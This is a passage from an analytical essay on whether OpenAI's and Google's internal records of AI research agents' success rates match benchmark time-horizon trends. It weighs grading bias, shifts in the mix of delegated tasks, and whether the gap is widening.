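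It matters whether failures come from the agent or from a vague request, because clearer instructions are a cheaper fix than a more capable model. An employer might still not care about the cause, since when vague requests make agents fail, people have to write better instructions or do the work themselves.

### Models, settings and graders

The ECI measures how capable a model is, while company records cover whatever models and settings the staff chose. If some researchers used older or cheaper models, comparing their results with the strongest model's index score would exaggerate the gap. Two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest, and someone directing four agents has less attention for each and may write worse instructions.

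Other differences favour the companies. In October, the median researcher used agent time worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and staff could use models that the public couldn't. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as its November figures, so some researchers had probably been using the model before its release.

OpenAI also graded its own agents with its own classifier. It had an interest in the result because it had publicly aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September and announced in the September post that it had succeeded. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents completed 35% of 4–8 hour tasks without help, which doesn't contradict that definition because it allows for human help and sets no success rate.

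If OpenAI's classifier missed mistakes in agents' work, their true success rates were lower than the published ones, and the real gap is larger than Naam's. TechRadar reports that work which appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes they reviewed, all of which had passed automatic tests.

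Google's record is harder to assess. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. That fits with short horizons on real tasks, but it is Google's judgment of itself. In a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores and results meant.

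Agents can be useful even if they often fail without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. A researcher can try an agent on a four-hour task, discard a bad result and still save time, as long as checking is quick. The poll was small, and everyone in it works for the company that makes the product.

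### Is the gap growing?

The pace of growth matters more to forecasts than the present gap, because a fixed gap would delay the forecasts without changing the growth rate they predict. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's 80% horizon would grow 33-fold in about a year and a half. If they doubled every 19 months, as in the slowest row of the table, the same growth would take about eight years.

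Naam argues that the gap is widening quickly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But that trend implies only about one doubling in four months, and missing one doubling is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, especially when both the tasks and the models were changing. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth.

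The longer comparison, from March to October, gives Naam some support if the slopes really changed. In that case, the 80% horizon would have grown by about 30% in seven months, whereas at METR's pace it would have at least tripled. If the slope stayed the same, the gap didn't widen. Success rates on tasks of less than an hour are the best evidence of whether the slope changed. If the 80% horizon barely grew, agents improved mainly at longer tasks and kept failing a similar share of the short ones.

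Agents could plausibly have become better at recovering from mistakes during long tasks while misunderstanding vague requests as often as before. Employers who need reliable results would then see little improvement, even as the 50% horizon rose quickly.

### Did the tasks change?

OpenAI warns that some of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate, Infobae reports. As a simplified example, suppose agents do only two tasks and their success rates stay at those OpenAI reported, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If monitoring grows from 20% to 50% of the work, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either task.

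OpenAI's September post offers some evidence of such a shift. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring, which both had very high success rates. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for helping colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had apparently begun taking these questions to agents.

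Human time is also a poor measure of how difficult monitoring is. Someone who watches a training run for six hours may spend most of that time waiting, so the task can be long without being difficult. If such tasks became more common in the groups of longer tasks, the 50% horizon would have grown faster than the agents' ability.

The opposite change may also have happened. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and they may also give agents harder problems of the same length once easier ones become routine. Success rates would then rise more slowly than the agents' abilities, and Naam's growing gap could partly reflect researchers' growing trust in the agents. The published figures don't show which change was larger.

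### What the replies add

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, appears to have answered Naam's comparison directly. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses it against a critic who had pointed to the fast growth in METR's horizons and the ECI. Hanania, who sees AI as a normal technology, takes the comparison as a sign that such charts can mislead. That is a fair use of the evidence on the present gap, but the evidence on growth is less clear.

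METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and thezvi adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Naam's view but doesn't refute it. Agents can speed up a company's research while failing most long tasks, because people choose where to use them and correct their work. METR also relied on an index of easily verified tasks, the kind of evidence Naam distrusts. He objects that Anthropic hasn't published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Anthropic.

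The figures at 50% success fit best with a lower level than on METR's chart but roughly the same growth. The figures at 80% are also consistent with much slower growth. A change in the tasks could have distorted either trend.

OpenAI could separate these possibilities with the records it already has. It could take a random sample of tasks from March, restore the code and data as they were then, and give October's agents the same instructions. The same graders would need to judge both sets of results, and they would preferably be people outside the company who didn't know which model had done the work. If the new agents did much better on both the short and the long tasks, that would mean the 80% horizon had grown and the change in what researchers delegate had hidden the growth.
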